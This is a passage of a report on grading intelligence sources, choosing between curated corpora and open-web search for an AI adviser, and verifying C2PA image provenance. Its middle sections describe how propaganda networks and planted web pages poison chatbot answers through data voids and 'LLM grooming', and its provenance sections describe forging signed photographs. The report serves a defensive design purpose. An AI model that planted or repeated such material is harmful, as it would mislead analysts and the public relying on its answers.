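If the second source copied the first, the probability stays at 59%. The copy would have appeared whether or not there were mines on the ships, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Software that did not detect the copying would report 89%, or 99.9% if it counted five versions of one report as independent.

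Often nobody knows whether a report is a copy. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that the allied service's unnamed source is the clerk. If he is, the second report was certain to repeat his story. The chance of receiving that report is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925 if crews loaded the mines, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 if they did not. The ratio of these chances is only about 1.6, which raises the probability that crews loaded the mines from 59% to 70%.

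If the ministry would deny the loading whether or not it happened, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability. A poor source's claim isn't necessarily evidence that the opposite is true.

### The Bayesian critique of the code

*From Unreliable Sources* mainly objects that the code never combines its letter and number, so a reader can't tell whether B3 outweighs C2. The essay treats the letter as a likelihood, the probability of the report if the event happened, and the number as a prior. Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the worked example, combines them by multiplying the two and dividing by the overall probability of receiving the report.

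Analysts can go wrong by neglecting either part. The essay's examples include the claims about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq, which analysts believed because they trusted the sources, without asking how plausible such laboratories were. In 1973, by contrast, Israeli intelligence kept its existing view and ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's plan to attack.

The number also doesn't work as a prior, because a 1 already depends on a second, independent source. An engineer who converts the 1 into a high prior and then multiplies by that source's likelihood ratio counts the source twice. The prior has to come from what the agency believed before any of the reports arrived.

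According to the essay, agreement between independent sources can produce knowledge even when each source is unreliable. Suppose two people each guess a seven-digit number. The chance that they give the same number is one in ten million, so if they do, they almost certainly have a common source of information. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, because seven people guessing at random will all answer "yes" about 0.8% of the time. In the strait case, two agents who independently name pier 4, the same two ships and Tuesday night are much more convincing than two who say that X is planning something.

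Each detail added by a single uncorroborated source makes the whole story less likely to be true. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball gave German intelligence a detailed account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the detail helped persuade people when it should have made them more doubtful.

The essay recommends a procedure in three stages:

1. Ask whether the matching reports have a common origin or could have arisen separately. Exiles who all want a foreign invasion may tell the same story without ever having met, so agreement counts for more when it goes against the sources' interests.
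2. Trace how the information travelled, using records of movements and communications where they exist. Sources can know each other and still be independent, provided that neither passed the content to the other. This stage should also rule out collusion between the sources and deception by a rival service.
3. Work out what the common origin was. If two agents independently report a purchase of aluminium tubes, for example, the purchase probably took place, but analysts must still judge whether the tubes were meant for rockets or for nuclear centrifuges.

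The essay also warns against using agreement from other sources to raise a source's reliability grade. If software updated these letter grades automatically on that basis, an opponent could create fifty accounts and raise their grades by having them confirm one another.

Its claim that a single source's report can never be more probable than the source is reliable is wrong as a general rule. With a prior of 80%, a report from the source in the worked example raises the probability to 96%, well above the source's 85% reliability.

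### Rating the report first and then adjusting for the source

Icard proposes a method that produces a single grade without anyone having to estimate a probability. The officer first gives the report its number, based on how well it fits the other evidence, and then adjusts that number according to the letter. An A improves it by three steps, a B by two and a C by one, while a D worsens it by one and an E by two. An F leaves it unchanged. The result always stays between 1 and 5. If the number is 6, the letter alone decides the result.

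| Letter | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 4 | Number 5 | Number 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The method is formally a logic of belief revision, in which new information re-ranks possible states of the world by plausibility. Software could apply the table in a few lines of code, and an auditor could check every result. The method also sensibly avoids penalizing unknown sources, which are graded F.

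The results overrate claims from trusted sources, though. The clerk's B2 becomes a 1, although his story still lacks independent confirmation. An A4 also becomes a 1, so a doubtful claim from an excellent source gets the same grade as a confirmed one. This repeats the mistake that analysts made over the Iraqi laboratories. If the grader chose the number to match the letter, the adjustment counts the source's record a second time.

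Icard admits that the sizes of the steps may seem somewhat arbitrary. The method gives the number the most weight because Samet's captains did, but newer results from Kelly and colleagues weaken that justification. How readers weigh the marks is also a poor guide to how they should weigh them. An agency could test the table by applying it to old reports that it now knows to be true or false, and checking whether those that come out as 1 were true more often than those that come out as 2.

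Icard also proposes sorting messages by whether the content is true, false or indeterminate, and whether the source is honest, dishonest or imprecise. This separates an honest mistake from a lie, which matters when officers decide whether to use the source again. But officers must then judge the source's intentions, often with little evidence.

Other researchers have adapted mathematical systems that represent ignorance directly. In subjective logic, an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A claim from the account that opened on Monday could start with all its weight on uncertainty, whereas a claim with strong evidence on both sides would have substantial belief and disbelief. A single probability of 50% could describe either case. Icard objects that people still have to supply the numbers, and do so inconsistently. In one study, officers' figures for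 the word "probable" ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. The objection applies equally to likelihood ratios that an analyst estimates by intuition, but much less to ratios that an agency calculates from reports it has since checked.

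## Choosing between an approved list of sources and the open web

An agency can grade a few hundred sources by hand, but a web search can return pages from millions of sites that nobody has graded. The agency therefore has to decide how much of the web its adviser may read.

### Four degrees of openness

The strictest option is a closed corpus, where the model has no search tool and the software retrieves passages only from an index that the agency has filled. This keeps the model from reading the open web, but it can still answer from what it learned in training, and an opponent may have got a document into the index.

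A more open option is web search with an enforced allowlist. The model can request any search, but a separate program discards results from unapproved domains before the model sees them. The program should follow redirects and check the final address, because an approved site may lead to an unapproved one. If the list contains example.org, the program should accept news.example.org but reject example.org.fake.net. A prompt injection can't switch the filter off, because the model doesn't run it. An exclusion list is looser because it blocks only known bad sites and admits everything else, including sites an opponent has just registered.

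Engineers can instead list trusted sites in the model's standing instructions and ask it to favour them. The model then chooses what to cite, and no software checks its choice.

With unrestricted search, the agency gives no guidance on which sources to use. A search company largely selects them instead, because the model mostly receives the pages that company ranks highest.

### The Icelandic comparison

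*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. It tested Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The government funds the service but doesn't control what it publishes. Iceland was then preparing for a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU.

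The researchers used a language model to write 287 questions spanning the public debate, and had Google's Gemini models answer each one in two modes. In the curated mode, software retrieved the closest matches from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. In the web mode, the model ran its own searches, but its prompt listed trusted domains and told it to prefer them. The study therefore compares a fixed set of articles with web search guided toward trusted sites, not with completely unguided search.

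Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the 574 answers. Some answers had more than one reviewer, so there were 551 evaluations in total. The reviewers scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

| Measure | Curated corpus | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
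| Reviewed answers with a flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Permitted reasons for a flag | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |
| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, where the question was answered | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where the question was answered | 87% | 72% |

The two flag rates aren't directly comparable, because reviewers judged curated articles, which editors had already vetted for trustworthiness, only on their age. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Reviewers most often objected that a page was partisan, an opinion piece, or a second-hand report when the original was available. Web answers cited nearly six sources each on average, so flags on about 10% of the citations affected a third of the answers.

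The curated mode's answer rate was low mostly because nobody had updated the articles since 2013. In 87% of the cases where it failed to answer, the model said that the articles did not contain enough information, as the prompt required. When the articles covered a question, the answers were about as accurate as those from the web, and reviewers judged more of them fit to publish.

Web answers with a flagged source did not differ significantly from other web answers on language, scope or freedom from invented content. An agency that checks only how well its adviser writes would therefore miss many bad sources.

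These figures are rough. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to show how often they would agree. Reviewers could also see which mode had produced an answer, and the researchers acknowledge that EU experts' own views may affect which outlets they trust.

### What a preference in the prompt achieves

The researchers ran the questions again with and without the trusted list in the prompt. Including the list raised the share of the model's citations that went to listed domains from 12% to 21%, but about four in five citations still went to other domains.

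A site that isn't on an approved list may still be a good source, and this list had odd gaps. It named nearly 100 domains, mostly public bodies and international organisations, but left out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Of the 11 Icelandic news outlets in a national survey that the researchers used, it included only one, and only that outlet's English-language section. It also included an Irish fishing magazine and European Movement Ireland, a pro-EU group, although the same prompt included an instruction not to rely on advocacy groups for facts. If engineers had enforced this list, every citation would have complied with it, but the service would have lost nearly all Icelandic news about the country's referendum.

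A whole domain can also be too coarse a unit to approve. Reviewers flagged the news site Vísir eight times, but every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece submitted by a member of the public. Where a site keeps such pieces in a separate section from its newsroom's reporting, the filter should approve each section separately.

Small technical changes may affect which sources a model cites more than the approved list does. In the main study, the model never cited RÚV in 287 web answers. In the reruns, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The reruns used the same model and search tool, but took place a few days apart from the main runs and collected the citations in a fixed format. An agency should recheck its adviser's citations after any software change.

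The choice of search provider also seems to matter a great deal. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models made by five companies. Differences between the companies explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality, which the researchers suspect is due more to the search systems than to the models. About 27% of citations came from an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question, and about 31% misrepresented the source. An allowlist can reduce the use of unsuitable sources, but not misrepresentation. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time, but 42% of its citations misrepresented the source.

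Enforced filters control which sites the model reads. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit research group, tested a list of 191 blocked sites on Anthropic's Claude. Its report, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), found that those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 without the list and 13 with it), possibly because unlisted sites carried the same claims. The sample was too small to show a difference in either direction.

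### How far an intelligence desk resembles the Icelandic service

Both answer questions where interested parties want to influence the answer, often in languages with little reliable material online. Both also lend their credibility to whatever they cite.

An intelligence desk's corpus should be much fresher, since new reports arrive every day. Its answer rate on familiar subjects ought to be well above 48.5%. A sudden crisis in a country the agency has neglected for ten years would look more like the Icelandic case. Unlike a member of the public, the desk can also respond to a gap by asking an agent or a satellite operator to find out.

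Propaganda is also more useful to the desk. One Icelandic reviewer flagged a source when an answer used it for facts, but thought the same source very appropriate in another answer about what people were arguing. Intelligence analysts often need sources to show what people are arguing, as with the defence ministry's denial about the dry dock.

The 35% figure doesn't indicate how much planted material an intelligence desk would meet, because the Icelandic reviewers mostly objected to partisan and opinion pieces, whereas a hostile service may create whole websites. An outside search also reveals to the search company what the analyst is interested in, a drawback beyond the study's scope.

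### False claims in live search results

Planting a false claim in AI answers can be very easy. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI feature reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to the software's poor handling of several sources and partly to activists on Reddit who write false stories for AI models to pick up.

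NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, began testing chatbots on false news claims before most of them could search the web. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to live web search.

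The remaining answers, in which the chatbots rejected the false claim, therefore rose from 51% to 65%. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 points and correct ones by 14. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the chatbots changed in other ways and NewsGuard used different claims in each audit.

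The choice of claims can change the result considerably. The rate had been 28.49% in June 2025, which NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* linked to that month's unusually heavy breaking news. It was a little over 28% in January 2026, when NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on just ten claims, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

A test in July 2026 had more encouraging results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Search engines are a useful baseline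 because an analyst without an AI adviser would probably use one. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines.

### Whether the Pravda network grooms models or fills gaps

The best-known case of suspected planting is the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that publish millions of articles a year and have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of the answers it tested. Many people concluded that the operators were writing for machines, a practice researchers call LLM grooming. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the network's articles have also turned up in a web archive that many developers use for training.

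In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of grooming. They argued that chatbots may cite propaganda sites because of data voids, subjects on which credible outlets have published little or nothing. For example, if only propagandists have written about a village, a chatbot that searches for the village will find only their articles.

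These explanations are compatible, because an opponent can look for gaps and fill them on purpose, as Sadeghi argues in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). There is also some evidence of intent. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026) describes leaked files, first reviewed by Bloomberg, in which a Moscow company under Western sanctions set out plans to influence search engines and chatbots through fake reference sites. The plans don't show whether the company succeeded.

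Three measurements from late 2026 give a better idea of the effect:

- The Global Disinformation Index asked Claude and a model from the French company Mistral about claims that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers, although many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.
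- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. AI assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones.

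The first two results differ mainly because the studies asked different kinds of questions. The Index chose questions about data voids, whereas Greene and Shapiro sampled much more widely. An agency's average question is probably closer to theirs, but its most urgent ones may be about a village or a pier that no newspaper has covered. Answers to such questions can also vary from one attempt to the next. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, Mistral's model sometimes found no evidence that it had and sometimes stated it as fact.

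The Latvian results fit neither of the popular explanations very well. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, so blocking its sites would have removed very little. Most of the others went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and these appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which data voids can't explain. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state. An agency would address more of the problem by labelling state media and checking answers in Russian separately from those in English.

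Exclusion lists work less well than allowlists against false material on respectable-looking sites, because an exclusion list misses a new site until somebody identifies it, while an allowlist blocks it from the start. Demos, a British think tank, studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims that a sanctioned Russian organisation had spread. About one in six answers supported the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

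### The case against an approved list

An approved list can exclude early warnings. A social-media account opened on Monday may be the first to report that minelayers will sail on Friday, but a sensible list would not include an account that new. Approved outlets might not carry the news until Saturday. Analysts can see such a post without the adviser relying on it, but the agency must build somewhere to show unapproved material and give staff time to look at it.

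If several ministries use the same list, they will also miss the same information, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Iceland's list was meant to support fact-checking, but it left out the main broadcaster. Each ministry could add its own sources. It could also run a random sample of questions on the open web every month and have someone look for good sources missing from the list.

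Lists go out of date as websites change owners and new experts start to publish. Review dates help staff keep existing entries current. Staff can find gaps in the list by checking the adviser's log of questions it couldn't answer. In the Icelandic study, such a log would have shown most of the subjects that the 2013 articles didn't cover.

The most serious objection to an approved list is political. Einarsson and colleagues warn that it concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it. An official can tilt advice in favour of a policy by removing every outlet that criticises it, without adding any false information. Outsiders can't check for this if a government doesn't name its approved sources, and the UAE Cabinet didn't name its own when it announced its AI advisers.

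Supporters of lists can reply that somebody always selects the sources, and that auditors can read a list more easily than a search company's ranking. This only partly answers the objection, because a search company usually has less interest in a particular minister's policy than the minister's staff do. The list should therefore belong to a unit outside the office that receives the advice, such as a records or analytic-standards unit. That unit should publish its criteria within government, give a written reason for each addition and removal, and let analysts appeal. An outside inspector should be able to see the list's whole history.

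An agency that buys a list leaves the choice of sources to a company. NewsGuard (2025) advertises its ratings as guardrails for AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models without them fail. Its ratings may still be good, but an agency should test them on its own questions. Sanctions lists give a narrower criterion with a legal basis, though suppliers don't seem to apply them reliably. Euronews (2026) reported in July that AI chatbots were citing Russian propaganda from an EU-sanctioned outlet.

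### A decision for 100 questions

By a rough calculation from the Icelandic rates, 51.5 out of 100 questions would go unanswered with the curated corpus, and 6 would get an answer with a flagged source. With the web, 8.5 would go unanswered and 35 would get an answer with a flagged source.

Suppose a missing answer costs one hour, because an analyst has to do the research by hand, and a badly sourced answer costs *b* hours to trace and correct:

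curated cost = 51.5 + 6*b*

web cost = 8.5 + 35*b*

The two take equal time when *b* is 43 / 29, or about 1.5 hours. The web takes less time overall if a badly sourced answer loses less than that, and the curated corpus takes less if it loses more.

A third choice is to try the corpus first and search the web only for the 51.5 questions it can't answer. If the web does as well on those as on the rest, 4.4 questions remain unanswered and the web adds 18 badly sourced answers to the corpus's 6. The total penalty is then 4.4 + 24*b*.

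| Hours lost to a badly sourced answer (*b*) | Curated corpus only | Web only | Corpus first, then web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 44 | 28 |
| 2 | 64 | 79 | 52 |
| 3 | 70 | 114 | 76 |
| 10 | 112 | 359 | 244 |

Trying the corpus first always beats using the web alone, but it beats using the corpus alone only while *b* is below about 2.6. In a background briefing on X's fishing industry, a bad source may waste an hour or two. In an answer about mines in the strait, one could contribute to a military decision, and no number of saved research hours would make up for that. The agency should therefore decide how open the search should be for each type of question.

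Labels could change the result. Suppose *b* is 3, but a clear warning on web material leads analysts to check it early and halves the time lost to a bad web source. The combined approach would then take 49 hours, against 70 for the corpus alone. The halving is an assumption. Einarsson and colleagues recommend testing how such signals affect readers but have not yet done so.

The calculation has other weaknesses, since a flagged source doesn't always make an answer wrong and reviewers never judged whether the curated articles were trustworthy. Software also needs to detect when the corpus has failed. The model's disclaimer is a poor trigger because it appeared in 70% of curated answers, but only about half of all curated answers failed to answer the question.

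### A tiered design

An agency can get most of the benefit of both approaches by admitting open-web material, labelling it, and keeping it apart from the rest:

1. The adviser answers first from the agency's own graded documents.
2. If those are not enough, it searches approved sites through an enforced filter. Each entry on the list has an owner, a reason, a review date and the topics for which the site is approved. The software saves every page it uses.
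3. If the question is still open, or if the analyst asks, a separate search covers the rest of the web. The results appear in their own panel under the heading "Unreviewed web material", with the date, the publisher and any known state ownership.

The software has to enforce the separation, because the Icelandic reruns show that an instruction in the prompt guarantees little. The third search should write to its own index, which the first two never read. A model may summarise the panel, but the summary should stay inside the panel, and the software should reject any citation to the panel in the main answer. Otherwise, a search could return an unreviewed claim a week later as if it came from one of the agency's own documents.

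An analyst who wants to use something from the panel must trace it to its original source, grade it and file it under their own name. The agency can remove pages from the panel's index if nobody has adopted them in this way after, say, 90 days. For the most serious questions, it can show the panel only to analysts and not to decision-makers.

In the strait case, the main answer would describe the loading and the ships' position but give no sailing date. The post about Friday would appear in the panel, marked as coming from an account with no record. The analyst could then ask the satellite company for another image of pier 4 on Friday morning.

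## Checking signed provenance for images, video and documents

A source's letter grade is useful only if the item came from that source. For pictures, a signed provenance record can help show where they came from. Suppose a foreign news agency publishes a photograph of a mobile missile launcher beside a coastal road in X, captioned "Near the strait, Thursday morning". The file carries Content Credentials, and a free online checker marks them "trusted".

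The standard behind Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), published in July, gives the current version as 2.4. The standard covers common image, video and audio formats, PDFs and Office files. The first consumer camera to create Content Credentials was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

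### From the shutter to the checker

C2PA (2026), in version 2.3 of its technical specification, calls the signed record a manifest. The launcher photograph would acquire one roughly as follows:

1. The camera writes **assertions**, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the location and a small copy of the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if the file changes, and adds this to the assertions. The hash ties the manifest to this one photograph.
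3. It lists the assertions in a **claim** and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can test the signature with a matching public key.
4. It attaches a **certificate**, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the named signer. If the camera is online, it can also get a timestamp from a trusted timestamping service.
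5. At the news agency, an editor crops the picture. The editing program creates a second manifest with a new hash, records the crop, lists the original photograph as an "ingredient" and signs with its own key.

The checker recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the newest manifest. It verifies the signature, traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list, and examines any timestamp. It should also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, meaning cancelled it before it expires.

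The checker can't recompute the hash of the uncropped original because it doesn't have that file. It relies on a stored result from the editing program, which tested the original when the editor opened it. If the picture matters to the analysis, the analyst should therefore ask the news agency for the original camera file.

The deployment guidance distinguishes three results. "Valid" means that the record and the content are intact, although the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the list. In the third case, the checker found no credentials. The word "trusted" could mislead an intelligence analyst, because the authorities on the list issue certificates to cameras and programs, and anyone can buy a camera. The certificate may name the company that made the editing program rather than the news agency that used it.

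### What the result establishes about the launcher

| What the checker finds | What the analyst can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The hash matches | Nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since the last signature | Whether somebody changed an unprotected part, such as the location |
| The signature matches the certificate | Somebody with access to this key signed the record | Whether that was the key's owner or a thief |
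| The certificate leads back to the trust list | A listed authority issued it | Whether the signer is honest |
| A trusted timestamp reads Thursday, 14:10 | The signed file existed by then | When the photographer took the picture |
| The history includes a camera's manifest | The editing program found a camera's signature on the original | Whether the camera was pointed at a launcher, a decoy or a screen |

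A signed photograph can still mislead. X's army could have parked an inflatable launcher by the road for the photographer to find. The caption could name the wrong coast, even if the news agency signed it along with the picture. Someone could also have photographed an image on a good screen, and the camera would still have signed the result. An analyst has to check for these problems in other ways, such as by comparing the bend in the road with satellite images.

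The main government guidance is *Content Credentials*, which the NSA issued in January 2025 with the Australian, Canadian and British cyber security centres. It warns that the metadata alone cannot show whether content is "true", and describes the metadata as claims about the content by an entity that verifiably signs them. The agencies say credentials can help establish who made an item, and when, where and how, but not why, which is often what an analyst most needs to know about a propaganda photograph.

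C2PA (2025) agrees in an explainer about its standard. It also explains that a timestamp shows that this exact file and its manifest existed at a given moment, which sets a latest possible date for the picture. A photographer could have taken the launcher picture in March and had it signed on Thursday.

Accurate provenance can also mislead. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how an opponent could discredit a genuine photograph. The opponent uses an AI editing tool to erase something trivial, such as a pebble, and the tool signs the result and correctly records that AI modified the picture. If the checker displays only "AI-modified", officials may dismiss a genuine photograph of a launcher as a fake. The report recommends showing where the edit was, with a small copy of the original. An AI adviser needs the same detail,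 so the software should give it the list of edits and their locations instead of a one-word label.

### The Nikon certificates

A camera can also sign a picture that it did not take. Nikon introduced Content Credentials on its Z6III camera in August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work demands a high level of trust. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes his first test, which used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to combine a picture from another camera with a black frame shot through the lens cap. The Z6III signed the result as a picture it had taken, and the public checker passed it. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

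Nikon suspended the service and emailed its registered users. In the email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Nikon says it confirmed "a technical issue" on 4 September and will invalidate every certificate it loaded onto cameras between the launch and the suspension. It tells users the credentials on their images are "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

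This did not stop the forgeries from passing verification. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera could go on signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The common checkers could detect revoked certificates, but did not check for them by default. When Horshack forced them to run this check, the forged pictures failed.

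Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025, some weeks after the email. When they later ran one of Horshack's pictures through two checkers, Adobe's reported the signature as valid and the other as invalid. Neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Agency staff need to switch on revocation checks and repeat them on stored files, because a picture that passed in early September 2025 should have failed by the end of the year. When a picture fails because its certificate was revoked, staff should treat it as unsigned and not count the failure against the photographer, since Nikon revoked the certificates behind genuine pictures along with those behind the pug.

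### How far to rely on the standard and its certified products

Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at NSA, carried out what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Apart from revocation, four of their findings matter to an analyst:

- **Timestamps.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an opponent can remove it and attach another without detection. An honest timestamping service won't backdate, so the replacement will normally be later. A launcher picture signed in March could then appear to date from this week.
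- **Unprotected fields.** The standard lets a camera leave some parts of a file out of the hash, partly so that people can remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the location. The researchers changed the location in one of its pictures, and a certified checker displayed the false place without a warning.
- **Expiry.** A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.
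- **Disagreement.** Certified checkers sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same file.

C2PA partly solves the problem of expiry by allowing a timestamp, which keeps the record valid for longer if it is added before the certificate expires. An agency should also save the full result of its first check, with the date, because a later check may fail for reasons unrelated to the picture.

C2PA began certifying products in June 2025 through its conformance programme, which covers tools that make credentials, tools that check them, and certificate authorities. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. The C2PA deployment guidance describes a pass to buyers as an independent signal of correct and secure implementation. Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the products' source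 code or how the products work.

Golaszewski and colleagues based their full study on version 2.2 of the specification and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, so some of this criticism may be out of date. They credit version 2.3 with adopting some of their suggestions, but say that the current version, 2.4, addresses none of their remaining concerns.

An agency can test a checker in an afternoon without settling the argument first. It can give the checker an intact signed file and four damaged ones: one with altered pixels, one with an altered location, one with a revoked certificate and one with a replaced timestamp. Staff will then know which of these problems the checker doesn't flag. The deployment guidance advises buyers of uncertified products to ask the vendor for a demonstration, but the same test makes sense for certified products too.

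### Recovering a record that somebody has stripped

Many pictures lose their manifest before they reach the analyst. A screenshot creates a new file without one, and most social-media platforms either remove it or compress the picture so that it no longer matches the hash. C2PA addresses this with **durable** credentials. The publisher keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository and links the picture to it in one or two ways.

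A watermark is an identifier hidden in the pixels, too faint for people to notice. It can survive a screenshot, and software can read it to find the stored manifest. A fingerprint is a code that software calculates from the picture's overall appearance, without changing the picture. A resized or compressed copy gives nearly the same code, so software can search the repository for a match. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review each match.

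Suppose the launcher picture reaches the analyst as a screenshot on a messaging app, and its watermark leads to the news agency's manifest. The hash in that manifest won't match the screenshot, because the screenshot is a different file. The manifest describes the agency's original, and somebody may have added a second launcher before taking the screenshot, so the analyst should get the original and compare the two by eye.

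Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the file's own manifest passes every check, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. They say a fingerprint match is too weak to show to the public but still useful to investigators.

Opponents can also attack the links between pictures and their provenance records. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that an opponent can make a forgery whose fingerprint or watermark matches that of a genuine picture, so that the forgery is linked to the genuine picture's history. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats a conflict between the watermark and the manifest as a concrete reason to investigate. The adviser should therefore send a picture with this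 conflict to an analyst rather than choose between the two records itself.

### Unsigned pictures

Most pictures have no credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, looked for them in 6,845 images, mostly from news sites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the images checked up to July 2026, or 0.22%, had credentials. Thirteen passed validation, one had expired, and one had changed after signing, which usually happens when a website's delivery software compresses the image. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than anyone else, and no camera maker had signed any.

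On these figures, a missing signature is practically no evidence that a news picture is forged. If 0.22% of genuine news pictures have credentials and forgeries never do, a forged picture is 1 / 0.9978, or about 1.002, times as likely as a genuine one to lack them.

A missing signature is much stronger evidence of forgery when the source signs everything. Suppose the satellite company signs all its images and only 2% lose the record on the way to the agency. An unsigned image in the company's name then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.02, or 50, in favour of forgery. If the analyst had put the chance of forgery at 1%, it rises to about 34%. The register of sources should therefore note which ones normally sign and when they started.

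NSA and its partners say that a lack of provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people may withhold it for privacy or lack the technology, but C2PA's deployment guidance tells readers to treat content with "missing or invalid" credentials cautiously. The agencies' advice fits the IPTC count much better, and C2PA's phrase combines two results that an analyst should treat separately. That may change. Young and colleagues report that California's AI Transparency Act requires large platforms to preserve credentials where feasible from January 2027 and new cameras to offer provenance data from 2028. An agency should repeat the count every year or so.

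Software that looks for signs of AI generation is a weak substitute for a signature. Its alarm can justify a closer look, but the adviser shouldn't reject a picture because of it. Microsoft's researchers speculate that their own detectors might be about 95% accurate on undisguised pictures from known generators. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incoming pictures are AI-made and the detector is right 95% of the time on both AI-made and genuine pictures. It catches 19 fakes and wrongly flags 49 genuine pictures, so only 28% of its alarms are correct. It would catch fewer fakes if an opponent disguised them.

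### Covert sources and hostile signers

The harbour clerk can't safely use a signing camera, because its manifest might record the device, place and time, details that X's security service would want to find on a phone. So his pictures will always arrive unsigned, and a rule that favours signed material would push the agency towards official photographers and away from its own agents.

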